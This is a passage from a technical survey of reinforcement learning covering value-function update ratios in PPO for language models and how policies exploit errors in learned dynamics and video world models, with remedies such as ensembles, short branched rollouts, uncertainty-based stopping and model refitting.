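Researchers have since combined pretraining with a faster value function. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) update the value function twice per policy update, at five times the policy's learning rate. Performance declined when they updated it only once. They conclude that a single update can't keep up with rapid changes in the policy, although the second update also doubles the value function's total training. Their method was used to train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters. *Li²SAO* (2026), a follow-up, notes that neither their pretrained value model nor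 the process for building it is public, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two settings and also changes the pretraining data. Only 5% of the starting policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 62% after 1,600 training steps. A value function that learns only from the starting policy therefore gets few examples of the long, correct answers that the policy later learns to write. Pretraining on responses from policies of different strengths made the value function's early predictions more accurate and led to a better final policy. The two training sets also differed in size, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. This approach addresses the lag before it arises, but it requires responses from policies stronger than the starting one.

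A better value function doesn't guarantee a better policy. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out long command-line tasks. In pilot runs, the value function's explained variance rose from −39 to 0.11 when they raised its learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's, but the reward stayed flat. Most hard tasks gave a reward of zero however much the agent had achieved, so even accurate predictions contained little information about how to improve. They went on to reward partial progress, and trained their final agent with both this reward and a pretrained value function.

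Besides giving bad estimates, a poor value function can damage the policy through parameters they share. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), the two share most of one network, and early updates to an untrained value function disrupt what the policy has already learned. Skipping the value function's pretraining lowered the score on a question-answering benchmark by about 9 points. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), training became more stable when policy updates were small and had low variance, which suggests that slowing the policy can be an alternative to speeding up the value function.

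### Choosing a ratio

For PPO on language models, two value updates per policy update and a value learning rate about five times the policy's are a reasonable starting point, but nobody has shown that they are the best choice. Explained variance on fresh responses, measured before the value function trains on them, shows whether the value function is helping. If explained variance is negative, it is better to try pretraining the value function before raising the ratio. Extra value updates also add significant computation, since the value function is often as large as the policy. Shen and colleagues' method took 27–40% longer per policy update than a method without a value function.

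The experiments don't establish a single update ratio for a hopper, but a practitioner can test whether the critic's lag is the problem. They can start by pausing the actor, running the current policy for fresh episodes, and comparing the critic's estimates with the returns. If training the critic further on the existing buffer closes the gap, the critic needs more updates or the actor fewer. If the gap closes only after training on the fresh episodes, the agent should collect more data between updates, because a higher update ratio would mostly reuse old data. If the gap remains after both, the problem may be the network's size or design, or errors in the Bellman targets.

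This check covers only the critic's values, but the hopper's actor follows their slopes. The practitioner therefore also needs to compare real returns at two or three update ratios, keeping the target networks' update speed and the amount of data fixed. Each ratio needs several runs, because on the pump task a bad ratio often made results inconsistent while hardly changing the average.

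## How do policies exploit a learned dynamics model?

A hopper that trains with a critic keeps acting in the real environment, where its falls correct the critic's overestimates, but one that trains inside a learned dynamics model may not get this correction. If the model wrongly predicts that the hopper will stay upright after a reckless landing, the policy collects the reward and learns to land that way more often. It can repeat this mistake for thousands of simulated rollouts before anyone runs it in the real environment.

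The model's errors also compound. Each prediction is the starting point for the next, so after a small error in the hopper's tilt, the model predicts the following step from a slightly wrong state. After enough steps, the rollout can reach states unlike any in the training data, where the predictions are little better than guesses. Some of these errors make the simulated hopper fall too early, and others keep it upright when it should fall. Training the policy on simulated reward favours behaviour that leads to the second kind.

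*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of this problem. Let $J(\pi)$ be the return a policy earns in the real environment and $\hat J(\pi)$ its return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$\hat J(\pi) > \hat J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi) < J(\pi')$$

so that switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. The paper proves that such a pair almost always exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite and the policy can vary its action probabilities continuously. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases where every policy earns the same return. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies doesn't help.

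The theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a pair, or that the two policies' returns differ by much. But a second result in the paper shows how large the difference can get. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, so that no return exceeds 100, and the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most 0.001. In the worst case, one policy's return can be about 9 points higher than another's in the model and about 9 points lower in reality.

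### Monsters that never fire

In the best-known example, Ha and Schmidhuber (*World Models*, 2018) trained an agent for a task based on the video game Doom. Monsters at the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent moves left or right to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the agent averages above 750 over 100 games.

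An agent moving at random played 10,000 games to provide training data. One neural network learned to compress each frame of these games into 64 numbers. A second network, which carries a memory from step to step, learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. It outputs a mixture of five bell curves instead of a single prediction, so it can represent events that can go either way, such as whether a monster fires. Together, the two networks form a learned dynamics model, or "world model".

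The policy, which Ha and Schmidhuber call the controller, has only 1,088 weights. They trained it by evolution inside the model. In each generation, 64 controllers each played 16 simulated games, and variations on the best ones formed the next generation. This method uses only the average survival time, so it never computes a gradient through the model. The model stayed fixed during training, and the controller played the real game only afterward.

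In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller learned to move so that the monsters never fired in some simulated games. If a fireball started to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving. Neither trick works in the real game. They note that the controller received the model's memory as an input, which is like letting a player read the game engine's internal state. This made it easier to find movements that pushed the model into states far from its training data.

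A policy can therefore exploit a model by trial and error, without gradients, if it can make many attempts against the same model. Because the model was fixed, like the critic with $\beta = 0$ in the earlier example, a slower controller would still have found the trick, but more slowly.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the model more random to counter this. The temperature, $\tau$, controls how widely the simulated next frame varies around the most likely one. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The table shows average scores, with the standard deviation across games.

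| Temperature $\tau$ | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the time limit in the model but did slightly worse than random movement in the real game. Exploitation does not explain all of this gap. At $\tau = 0.1$, the model always predicted that the monsters would not fire, whatever the agent did, so almost any controller would have scored well and none could have learned to dodge.

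At higher temperatures, the simulated monsters do fire, and the randomness makes it harder to stop them with a precise sequence of moves. TD3's target policy smoothing works in a similar way. At $\tau = 1.15$, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored better in the real game. Raising the temperature further made the simulated game so hard that the controller learned a safer but less successful strategy.

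The score in the model fell with every increase in temperature, while the score in the real game rose and then fell. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore needed the real game to find the best temperature. They don't report repeated training runs, so some of the difference between $\tau = 1.00$ and $\tau = 1.15$ may be luck.

### Training in one model

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, studied simulated robots, including a version of the hopper. They started with a plain method that repeats three steps:

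1. The current policy collects data in the real environment (3,000 time steps for most robots).
2. A neural network trains on all the data so far to predict how each action changes the state.
3. The policy trains inside this network until its simulated return stops rising.

Unlike the Doom model, this one gets new data from the latest policy in every round, so some of its errors are temporary. But performance on the harder tasks was still very unstable. The policy tended to move into regions with little data, where it benefited from the model's errors.

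The usual safeguards against overfitting don't prevent this. Testing the model on held-out data measures how well it predicts states similar to those it trained on, but the policy moves away from those states. Kurutach and colleagues also found that testing the policy from new starting states in the same model wasn't enough, because the model tends to make the same mistakes there.

Part of the trouble was that the plain method computes a slope through every step of a rollout, although nobody trained the model to have accurate slopes. Kurutach and colleagues replaced this with TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), which uses the model only to simulate outcomes and limits how far each update can change the policy. Training became more stable and the final policies were much better, but exploitation continued. When they used TRPO with a single model on a simulated swimming robot, each round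 of policy training ended with a higher return in the model but a lower real return. Small updates evidently don't help enough if the policy can make many of them before the model is corrected.

### Training in several models

The ME-TRPO algorithm trains several models on the same data. The models differ only in their random initial weights and the order in which they process the data. At each simulated step, the algorithm picks one model at random to predict the next state. A reckless landing that works in only one of five models then fails most of the time, so the policy has little reason to learn it.

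The ensemble also determines when the policy should stop training and collect new data. After every five policy updates, the algorithm tests the policy separately in each of the $K$ models and calculates the share in which it has improved:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat J_k(\pi_{\text{new}}) > \hat J_k(\pi_{\text{old}})\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Training continues as long as the share is above 70%, or at least four models out of five. If the policy keeps failing this test for 25 updates, the robot collects more real data, all the models retrain, and the next round begins.

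This rule directly limits how far the policy can outpace the models. The number of policy updates per batch of real data depends on how long most of the models continue to show an improvement. Shah and colleagues' adaptive schedule for the pump controller instead varies the number of critic updates.

Kurutach and colleagues compared ensembles of 1, 5, 10 and 20 models. Performance kept improving with more models, most noticeably for HalfCheetah and Ant, whose movements are harder to predict. They reported these results only as learning curves and didn't give numbers for the size of the gains.

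How the algorithm combined the predictions also mattered. Using the mean or median of five models' predictions didn't prevent exploitation, and performance on HalfCheetah declined late in training. Averaging produces a single prediction that has its own errors and doesn't show how far the models differ. Picking a model at random for each step was the most robust option across the tasks.

In their tests of the stopping rule, Kurutach and colleagues tried stopping the policy's training according to its real return, which a practical algorithm couldn't measure after every few updates. Surprisingly, this was too cautious. The policy explored too little, so the models had poor data to learn from. Some exploitation can therefore be useful, as long as the robot soon tries the policy in the real environment and the models learn from the failure. Stopping after a fixed number of updates also worked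 well, but only if the number was right for the task.

The full method matched leading algorithms that learn without a model, using about a hundredth of the real data. However, the tasks lasted only 100 or 200 steps, compared with 1,000 for the standard hopper, which gave errors less time to build up. A hopper run also took about 51 hours on one graphics processor, most of it spent training the models.

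### Errors that every model shares

An ensemble can only guard against errors on which its models differ. Suppose a change to the policy really costs $c$ points, and model $k$ estimates its effect as

$$-c + b + e_k$$

where $b$ is an error that all the models share and $e_k$ is an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. In a large ensemble, the share of models that show an improvement is $\Phi\big((b-c)/\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

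With $c = \sigma = 1$ and no shared error ($b = 0$), only 16% of the models predict an improvement, so the change fails ME-TRPO's test. With a shared error of 3 points, 98% do, and the policy keeps training in the wrong direction. A harmful change passes the 70% threshold if $b$ exceeds $c$ by more than about half of $\sigma$. Adding models makes the test less noisy but doesn't reduce $b$.

ME-TRPO's models are likely to share errors because they have the same design and learn from the same data. If the data contain no landings at a certain tilt, the models have to extrapolate. Their different random initial weights may lead them to different predictions, and the disagreement then reveals the gap in the data. But if their shared design leads them all to predict a safe landing, comparing their predictions won't reveal the error.

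*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) raises a similar objection to methods that penalise a policy for entering states where the model is uncertain. These methods rely on the model's uncertainty being high where its predictions are wrong, but generative models can have low uncertainty even on inputs far from their training data.

### Robots trained inside video models

Some learned dynamics models now generate video. A robot policy receives a generated camera image and an instruction, then chooses a short series of arm movements. The model generates the next few frames, and a separate network judges from them whether the robot completed the task.

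In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked a policy's success rate in a learned video model and in LIBERO, a conventional simulator of household tasks that stood in for the real environment. Success in the video model kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged. After they retrained the model on recordings of the improved policy, the two rates moved closer together again.

They also checked whether the extra recordings helped simply by adding data. With 1,500 recordings of the original policy, training in the model gave an average success rate of 75.8% on two groups of LIBERO tasks. Another 1,000 recordings of the original policy raised this only to 77.5%, whereas 1,000 recordings of the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from covering the policy's new behaviour, as one would expect if the policy had outpaced the model.

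Video models also tend to err towards predicting success. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful action sequences and ran the altered versions to see which ones failed. On one group of LIBERO tasks, a publicly released model predicted success for 79% of 484 failing sequences. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average rating was only 0.002 higher for successful sequences than for failing ones, so its ratings barely distinguished the two. On two other groups of tasks, the model rated 66% and 55% of failures as successes. On a fourth, it rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated nearly all the successful sequences as failures.

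The problem also occurred on a physical robot arm, where a video model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations generated an ending closer to success than to failure for 27 of 30 failing sequences. Xu and colleagues didn't train a policy against any of these errors, so their results show that spurious peaks are common, but not how often a policy finds them. An ensemble might not help much, because models trained mostly on successes would probably all overpredict success.

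This kind of optimism can be largest for the weakest policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared a video model's predicted success rates for robot policies with those measured in a conventional simulator, across 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. A line fitted to the results for a baseline model implies that a policy with a true success rate of 20% would appear to succeed about 27% of the time, mainly because the generated videos showed failed grasps as successful. Further training on altered action sequences reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

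Other video models predict success fairly well. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a model on a robot's autonomous play, and the model's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones across a wide range of policies. This makes the model useful for comparing existing policies, but a policy that trains inside it for a long time can still find errors that the comparison didn't reveal.

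Another option is to train a separate network to detect the video model's errors. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to predict how far generated videos differ from real recordings of the same actions. During policy training, the method multiplies the reward by $1 - \alpha H$, where $H$ is the predicted severity of the error and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the detector learns from actual mistakes, it could catch errors that every member of an ensemble shares.

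This raised average success in LIBERO from 48.7% to 63.7% with the video model held fixed, compared with 60.9% for the best alternative. On a physical robot, successes rose from 27 to 32 out of 40 trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The detector is also a learned evaluator, so a policy could in principle learn to exploit its errors.

A policy can still benefit from training in a model that it can exploit. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in a video model with rollouts of up to 40 steps, then tested it on real robot arms with 50 attempts per task. Its success rate rose from 4% to 72% at putting a toy eggplant into a sink, from 8% to 78% at putting it into a basket, and from 40% to 58% at opening a drawer, but stayed at 62% at closing one. It outperformed a policy trained in a conventional simulator on three of the four tasks. A policy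 that starts out as weak as this one was with the eggplant can gain far more from the accurate parts of a model than it loses because of the errors.

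## Why do short rollouts limit the damage?

One way to use a learned model where it is accurate is to end each rollout before small errors compound. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) built MBPO (Model-Based Policy Optimization) on this idea in *When to Trust Your Model*. Its rollouts can be as short as a single step, and on some simulated robots it needed only about a tenth of the real data that SAC did. Short rollouts can't correct an error in the first simulated step, though, and they rely mostly on a critic to estimate long-run value.

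### Starting from real states

In ME-TRPO and many similar methods, a simulated rollout begins where a real episode begins. To train the hopper's policy on the 800th step, the model must first make 799 predictions in a row, and by then the simulated state may barely resemble any real one. This is one reason researchers tested such methods on shortened tasks.

MBPO starts each rollout from a state that the robot has really visited, which can come from any point in an episode. Janner and colleagues call this a *branched rollout*, because it branches off from real experience. The length of the rollout then no longer depends on the length of the task. Training goes as follows:

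1. An ensemble of seven neural networks trains on all the real data so far, to predict the next state and the reward.
2. The hopper takes one real step, which goes into a buffer of real data.
3. The algorithm draws 400 states at random from this buffer. From each one, the current policy acts for $k$ steps inside the ensemble, with a randomly chosen network making each prediction. The simulated steps go into a second buffer.
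4. SAC updates its actor and critics, typically 20 to 40 times, mostly on simulated steps.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat 1,000 times before the networks train again.

Even with $k = 1$, the agent gets 400 simulated steps for every real one. The current policy chooses the actions in these steps, though the starting states still come from older policies. The critic can therefore train on examples of what the current policy would do in those states, which an ordinary replay buffer lacks. SAC can also make many updates without repeating the same few recorded steps.

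### How long should a rollout be?

Janner and colleagues derived a bound on how far a policy's real return can fall short of its return in branched rollouts. Let $\pi$ be the current policy and $\pi_D$ the older policy that collected the real data. Then

$$\eta[\pi] \;\ge\; \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\epsilon_{m'}\right]$$

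The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\eta[\pi]$ is the discounted return of $\pi$ in the real environment.
- $\eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]$ is the return when $\pi_D$ acts in the real environment up to a random branching point and $\pi$ then acts in the model for $k$ steps.
- $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step.
- $\epsilon_\pi$ is the policy's shift, the largest distance in any state between the action probabilities of $\pi$ and $\pi_D$.
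- $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error on the new policy. It is the distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state, averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits, at whichever time step this average is largest.

Both distances are total variation distances. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1.

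The rollout length only affects the expression in square brackets. (Janner and colleagues split the part with $\epsilon_\pi$ into two terms, which add up to the one shown here.) That part shrinks as $k$ grows, because longer rollouts contain more of the current policy's behaviour and less of the old policy's. The part with $\epsilon_{m'}$ grows, because every simulated step adds model error. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps saves $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ and costs $\epsilon_{m'}$, so another step is worthwhile as long as

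$$\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_{m'}$$

For the first step ($k=0$), this means the model is worth using if its error on the new policy is smaller than the policy's shift. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best rollout length is 11 steps for a model error of 0.09 and 69 steps for an error of 0.05. If the error is 0.1 or more, the best length is zero.

These lengths show how the two penalties trade off, but the bound guarantees nothing at such error levels. With $\epsilon_{m'} = 0.05$ and $k = 69$, it allows the real return to be lower by about $1{,}690\,r_{\max}$, although no return can exceed $100\,r_{\max}$. For the model with an error of 0.09, choosing 11 steps instead of none tightens the bound by less than 1%.

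### Why a more cautious bound rules out the model

The error $\epsilon_{m'}$ is hard to know in advance, because the model has trained on the old policy's data. Janner and colleagues therefore first derived a bound that uses only $\epsilon_m$, the model's error on the old policy. In the same form, the part that depends on $k$ is

$$\frac{\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)$$

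Each extra step now adds at least $2\epsilon_\pi$ to the error bound and removes at most $\epsilon_\pi$, so the best rollout length $k$ is always zero, even if the model is perfect on the old policy's data.

This bound is so pessimistic because it doesn't account for how accurately the model predicts the results of new behaviour. To measure that, Janner and colleagues trained models on one policy's data, then kept improving the policy without refitting the models. The models' errors grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but more slowly for models trained on more data.

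They approximate this growth with a straight line, $\epsilon_{m'} \approx \epsilon_m + s\,\epsilon_\pi$, where $s$ is the increase in model error per unit of policy shift. The first simulated step is then worthwhile if

$$\epsilon_m < (1-s)\,\epsilon_\pi$$

The cautious bound corresponds to $s = 2$, and any $s$ of 1 or more rules out using the model. The measurements show that $s$ falls with more data, but they don't establish that it falls below 1 in the bound's units, because they express policy shift as KL divergence, which the bound does not use.

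Surprisingly, the straight line also implies that the best rollout length can be longer when the policy changes faster. Suppose $\epsilon_m = 0.02$ and $s = 0.5$. If the policy shifts by 0.1 between refits, the best rollout length is 36 steps. If it shifts by 0.2, the best length rises to 51, because the old policy's data go out of date faster than the model does. Even with the longer rollouts, the amount by which the real return may fall short nearly doubles, and it increases with the policy's shift at every rollout length.

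### What happened on the hopper

The best rollouts on the hopper were much shorter than 69 steps. The most successful schedule used one-step rollouts for the first 20,000 real steps, then lengthened them gradually, reaching 15 steps after 100,000. Using one-step rollouts throughout training retained much of the benefit. The hopper still learned with 200-step rollouts, but less well, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning.

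MBPO learned to hop from the equivalent of 14 minutes of real experience. On Ant, it performed as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. MBPO's many updates explain little of this speed, since SAC learned only slightly faster when Janner and colleagues gave it as many updates using only real data.

They also looked for model exploitation directly. They ran the actions from a 450-step sequence of hops through the model 1,000 times. The predictions spread increasingly far apart, and the regular up-and-down motion gradually disappeared. Yet a trained policy's returns in the model were highly correlated with its returns in the real environment. Some correlation is expected, because a hopper that stays upright collects reward at every step in both. Stronger evidence against exploitation is that returns in the model tended to be *lower* than real returns, on the other robots as well,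 whereas a policy that exploited the model would have higher returns in the model.

Short rollouts aren't the only reason for this, because MBPO also uses an ensemble of models and refits it regularly. Shorter rollouts did better with those safeguards in place, so the comparison doesn't show that they would be safe with a single model, or with one that never sees new data. The long rollouts may also have failed without any exploitation, because predictions hundreds of steps ahead contain little information about how to hop.

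### What the critic has to estimate

A rollout that stops after $k$ steps doesn't include the rewards that come later. MBPO estimates these with SAC's critics, whose estimate for the last simulated state goes into the Bellman target. If the hopper earns a steady reward and $\gamma = 0.99$, then 99% of its discounted return comes after the first step, 86% after the first 15 and 37% after the first 100. With short rollouts, most of the estimated return therefore comes from the critics.

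A short rollout gives limited protection because the critic still estimates the value of the state where it ends. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the hopper will stay upright after a reckless landing. In a single-step rollout, this error directly adds only one step's reward, perhaps 2.5 points. But the critic may value the predicted state at 250 points, the value of hopping well forever. The Bellman target for the landing is then about 250 points, when the true value is close to zero. A single wrong prediction can therefore mislead the actor almost as badly as a long false rollout would.

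Short rollouts keep a model's errors from compounding, but if the model's first predicted step is wrong, the remedy is to try that action in the real environment and refit the model to the result.

The critic also trains many more times per real step than in ordinary SAC, which brings back the risk of overfitting and divergence. Simulated data can reduce this risk, but only if the rollouts are varied enough.

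### Stopping when the models disagree

A fixed schedule gives every rollout the same length, although the model may predict steady hopping well and awkward landings badly. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) introduces MACURA, an algorithm that works like MBPO but lets the length depend on where the rollout goes. At every simulated step, MACURA checks how much the ensemble's networks disagree about the next state. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold $\kappa$, it stops the rollout and discards that step.

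The threshold adapts during training. In each round of rollouts, MACURA records the disagreement at the first simulated step, where the model should be fairly reliable because the starting states are real. It takes the level that 95% of the rollouts stay below, $\hat{u}_i$ for round $i$, and averages it over all $K$ rounds so far:

$$\kappa = \frac{\xi}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\hat{u}_i$$

The factor $\xi$ sets how much disagreement to tolerate. Even reliable predictions accumulate some error, so no rollout lasts more than 10 steps.

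MACURA also slows the policy's changes while the model is poor. If early stops leave the buffer of simulated data half full, SAC makes only half of its maximum number of updates. When Frauenknecht and colleagues fixed the number of updates instead, performance on a simulated humanoid fell moderately.

On five simulated robots, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO on most tasks, with the clearest gains on Ant and the humanoid. Its final performance was also often better than SAC's. Part of the advantage came from exploration, because in the main comparison MACURA added random noise to its actions in the environment and MBPO didn't. With the same noise and a carefully tuned schedule of rollout lengths, MBPO could compete with MACURA on some robots. When neither method used noise, MACURA still did better on most of the five robots.

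The right tolerance also varied a lot between tasks. Frauenknecht and colleagues used $\xi = 0.3$ for the two-legged walker and $\xi = 30$ for the hopper. On the humanoid, learning became unstable when they set the tolerance too high, which they attribute to model exploitation. Learning also became unstable when they set the tolerance too low. They suspect that strict filtering left only a narrow range of simulated steps, and the critics overfitted to them.

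### Counting error along the whole rollout

MACURA checks each step separately, so a rollout can pass every check and still drift far from reality. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Infoprop, a method that tracks the model error accumulated over a rollout.

Infoprop also changes how the simulated state moves forward. MBPO and MACURA pick one network at random for each step, so the differences between networks add randomness to the rollout. Infoprop estimates how much of the spread in the predictions comes from the environment and how much from the networks' disagreement, and reduces the influence of the disagreement. It then calculates how uncertain the true next state remains, which the paper calls information loss.

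A rollout stops when the loss on a single step exceeds the level that 99% of predictions on real data stay below, or when its total loss exceeds a fixed limit. That limit is 100 times the loss of a very accurate prediction (one in the best 1%), so a rollout of such accurate steps could continue for 100 steps, while one with ten times the loss per step would end after about 10.

On the hopper, Infoprop's simulated states stayed close to the real distribution for up to 100 steps, while MBPO's and MACURA's included severe outliers. Across four robots, Infoprop performed as well as or better than MACURA, and its rollouts were longer on all but Ant. Short rollouts are therefore only a rough substitute for accurate ones, and a method that can detect its own errors can use longer rollouts.

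But better simulated data didn't always produce a better policy. On the humanoid, Infoprop became unstable late in training even though its simulated states still resembled real ones. The critic's training error jumped when performance dropped, and more updates per real step made the instability start earlier. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore attribute the instability to an overfitted critic.

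A test on the hopper supports this explanation. Tightening the limit for a single step from 99% to 97% gave the most accurate data of any setting tried, but returns became unstable throughout training. Loosening it to 99.99% made learning more stable than it was at the standard setting. Adding layer normalisation to the actor and critic made learning stable even with the strict limit. Once the model's errors were removed, the critic became the weak point, and shorter or cleaner rollouts no longer helped.

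### Where single-step rollouts fail

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one family of simulated robots, the MuJoCo tasks in OpenAI Gym. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) tested MBPO on the DeepMind Control Suite, a different set of tasks that runs on the same physics engine, using single-step rollouts throughout. Their version beat SAC, the same algorithm without the simulated data, on six Gym tasks, as expected. But on six of 15 Control Suite tasks, it never improved on a random policy (their later paper counts seven). SAC learned those tasks with the same settings.

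Compounding error can't explain a failure with single-step rollouts, and the first prediction was already bad. On the Gym tasks, the model's average error on recorded data settled well below 25% of the size of the correct answer. On the failing tasks it stayed above 25%, and on two hopper tasks it exceeded 100%. Returns fell as the researchers mixed more simulated data into training. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, even a small share of simulated data severely reduced returns.

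The failure doesn't look like model exploitation either. Exploitation should make the critic's value estimates too high. They were too high on two tasks with a four-legged robot, but on most of the failing tasks, training on simulated data had made them far too low or close to zero, so the policy wasn't pursuing falsely high values there.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then replaced the learned model with the true simulator, which made every simulated step correct. The policy now improved on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks tested it still learned no faster than SAC per real step. So model error was a major cause, but perhaps not the only one. MBPO made 20 updates per real step in these tests, and periodically resetting the actor and critic helped on some tasks, which suggests that heavy training was damaging the networks. SAC with the same resets did even better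 on most tasks.

In their follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) trace much of the problem to two details of how MBPO's model learns. Its networks predict the change in state and the reward together, with one combined training error. In the Control Suite, rewards lie between 0 and 1, while the numbers that describe the state can change by much more. For example, predicting a change of 9 when the true change is 10 gives a squared error of 1, while predicting no reward when the true reward is 0.5 gives a squared error of only 0.25. Training then concentrates on the state and neglects the reward.

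To check this, they fed the model recordings from a SAC agent that had already learned to stand. The recordings contained many high rewards, but the model still predicted rewards near zero. Since good data didn't remove the error, it was lasting error in the sense used earlier, and neither a slower policy nor more frequent refitting would have fixed it. When they rescaled the state and reward to comparable sizes, the reward predictions became accurate and the critic's estimates recovered.

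The networks also predicted the change in state instead of the next state itself, which made the predictions much more uncertain on the standing task. Fixing either problem alone helped little across the seven failing tasks, but with both fixed, MBPO outperformed SAC on five of them and kept its good results on Gym.

Stopping rollouts based on uncertainty wasn't enough to avoid these failures. MACURA did no better than a random policy on the standing task until Barkley and Fridovich-Keil repaired its model. The same was true of M2AC, an earlier method that filters out uncertain simulated steps and lowers their rewards. This would be expected if every network in the ensemble shared the error, because their predictions would then agree on a reward near zero.

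The two tasks that remained unsolved both use a hopper designed differently from Gym's. Its state includes a sensor reading of the force on the foot, which changes abruptly when the foot touches the ground. MBPO's networks describe each predicted number with a single bell curve, which fits such changes badly. Without the sensor, the repaired MBPO matched SAC at standing but still fell short at hopping.

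## How much do refitting the model and slowing the policy help?

Shorter rollouts can't correct a model's first-step errors, but refitting the model on real data often can. The policy can take a few small steps between refits, so that the model always describes roughly what the policy does, or it can train for a long time in each model and leave the correction to the next refit. Both approaches worked on simulated robots. But in a battle game with ten heroes, a policy collapsed repeatedly even though its model kept learning from the policy's latest real games.

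### A game between the policy and the model

Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse model-based learning as the two-player game described earlier, between a policy $\pi$ that maximises its return in the model, $\hat J(\pi)$, and a model that fits the policy's real data. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the real environment, the amount by which $\pi$ falls short of it has three parts:

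$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{best policy underrated}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi)}_{\text{unfinished training}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)}_{\text{current policy overrated}}$$

The third part becomes large when the policy exploits the model, and refitting the model on the current policy's own data makes it small. Training the policy for longer reduces the second part, which can't be positive once $\pi$ is the best policy in the model. So the formula gives no reason to stop training early, as long as the model is refit afterward.

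The first part can stay large even when neither player can do any better. For example, suppose a hopper has learned to stand still, and its model predicts standing perfectly but wrongly predicts that every hop ends in a fall. Standing still is then the best policy under the model, and the model is accurate about everything the policy does, so the hopper never hops. Refitting on the policy's own data rules out exploitation here, but the model would learn that hopping works only through exploration.

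Rajeswaran and colleagues prove that the third part is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\sqrt{\epsilon_M}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R_{\max}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\epsilon_M$ is the model's error on the policy's data, measured as a KL divergence. This is too loose to use as a guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, keeping the bound below 10 points out of a possible 100 requires an error of less than about 0.0000003.

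### Four ways to take turns

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested all four combinations of small and large updates to the policy and the model. The tasks were turning a valve with a three-fingered claw, turning a four-legged robot to face a given direction, reaching for a point with a robot arm, and rotating a pen with a 24-joint hand. They ran each combination five times per task.

| Scheme | Policy | Model | Result |
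|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | small step | small step | nearly 100% success in the end, but much slower and with large swings |
| Both fast | long training in the current model | full refit to the last policy's data | no consistent progress |
| Slow policy | a few small steps | full refit to recent data | steady improvement, fastest overall |
| Slow model | long training in the current model | gradual refit to all data so far | steady improvement, somewhat slower |

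The first scheme wastes data because the policy takes only one small step for each batch of real experience. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the second scheme's failure to abrupt changes in both the policy and the model. For example, a hopper might have two reckless landings, A and B, that both end in a fall. After the hopper tries A and falls, the model learns that A fails but may still predict that B works. The policy switches to B, and the hopper falls again. If the model is then refitted only to the data on B, it can forget what it learned about A, and the policy goes back to A. Pooling the data breaks this cycle because the model has to fit both falls at once.

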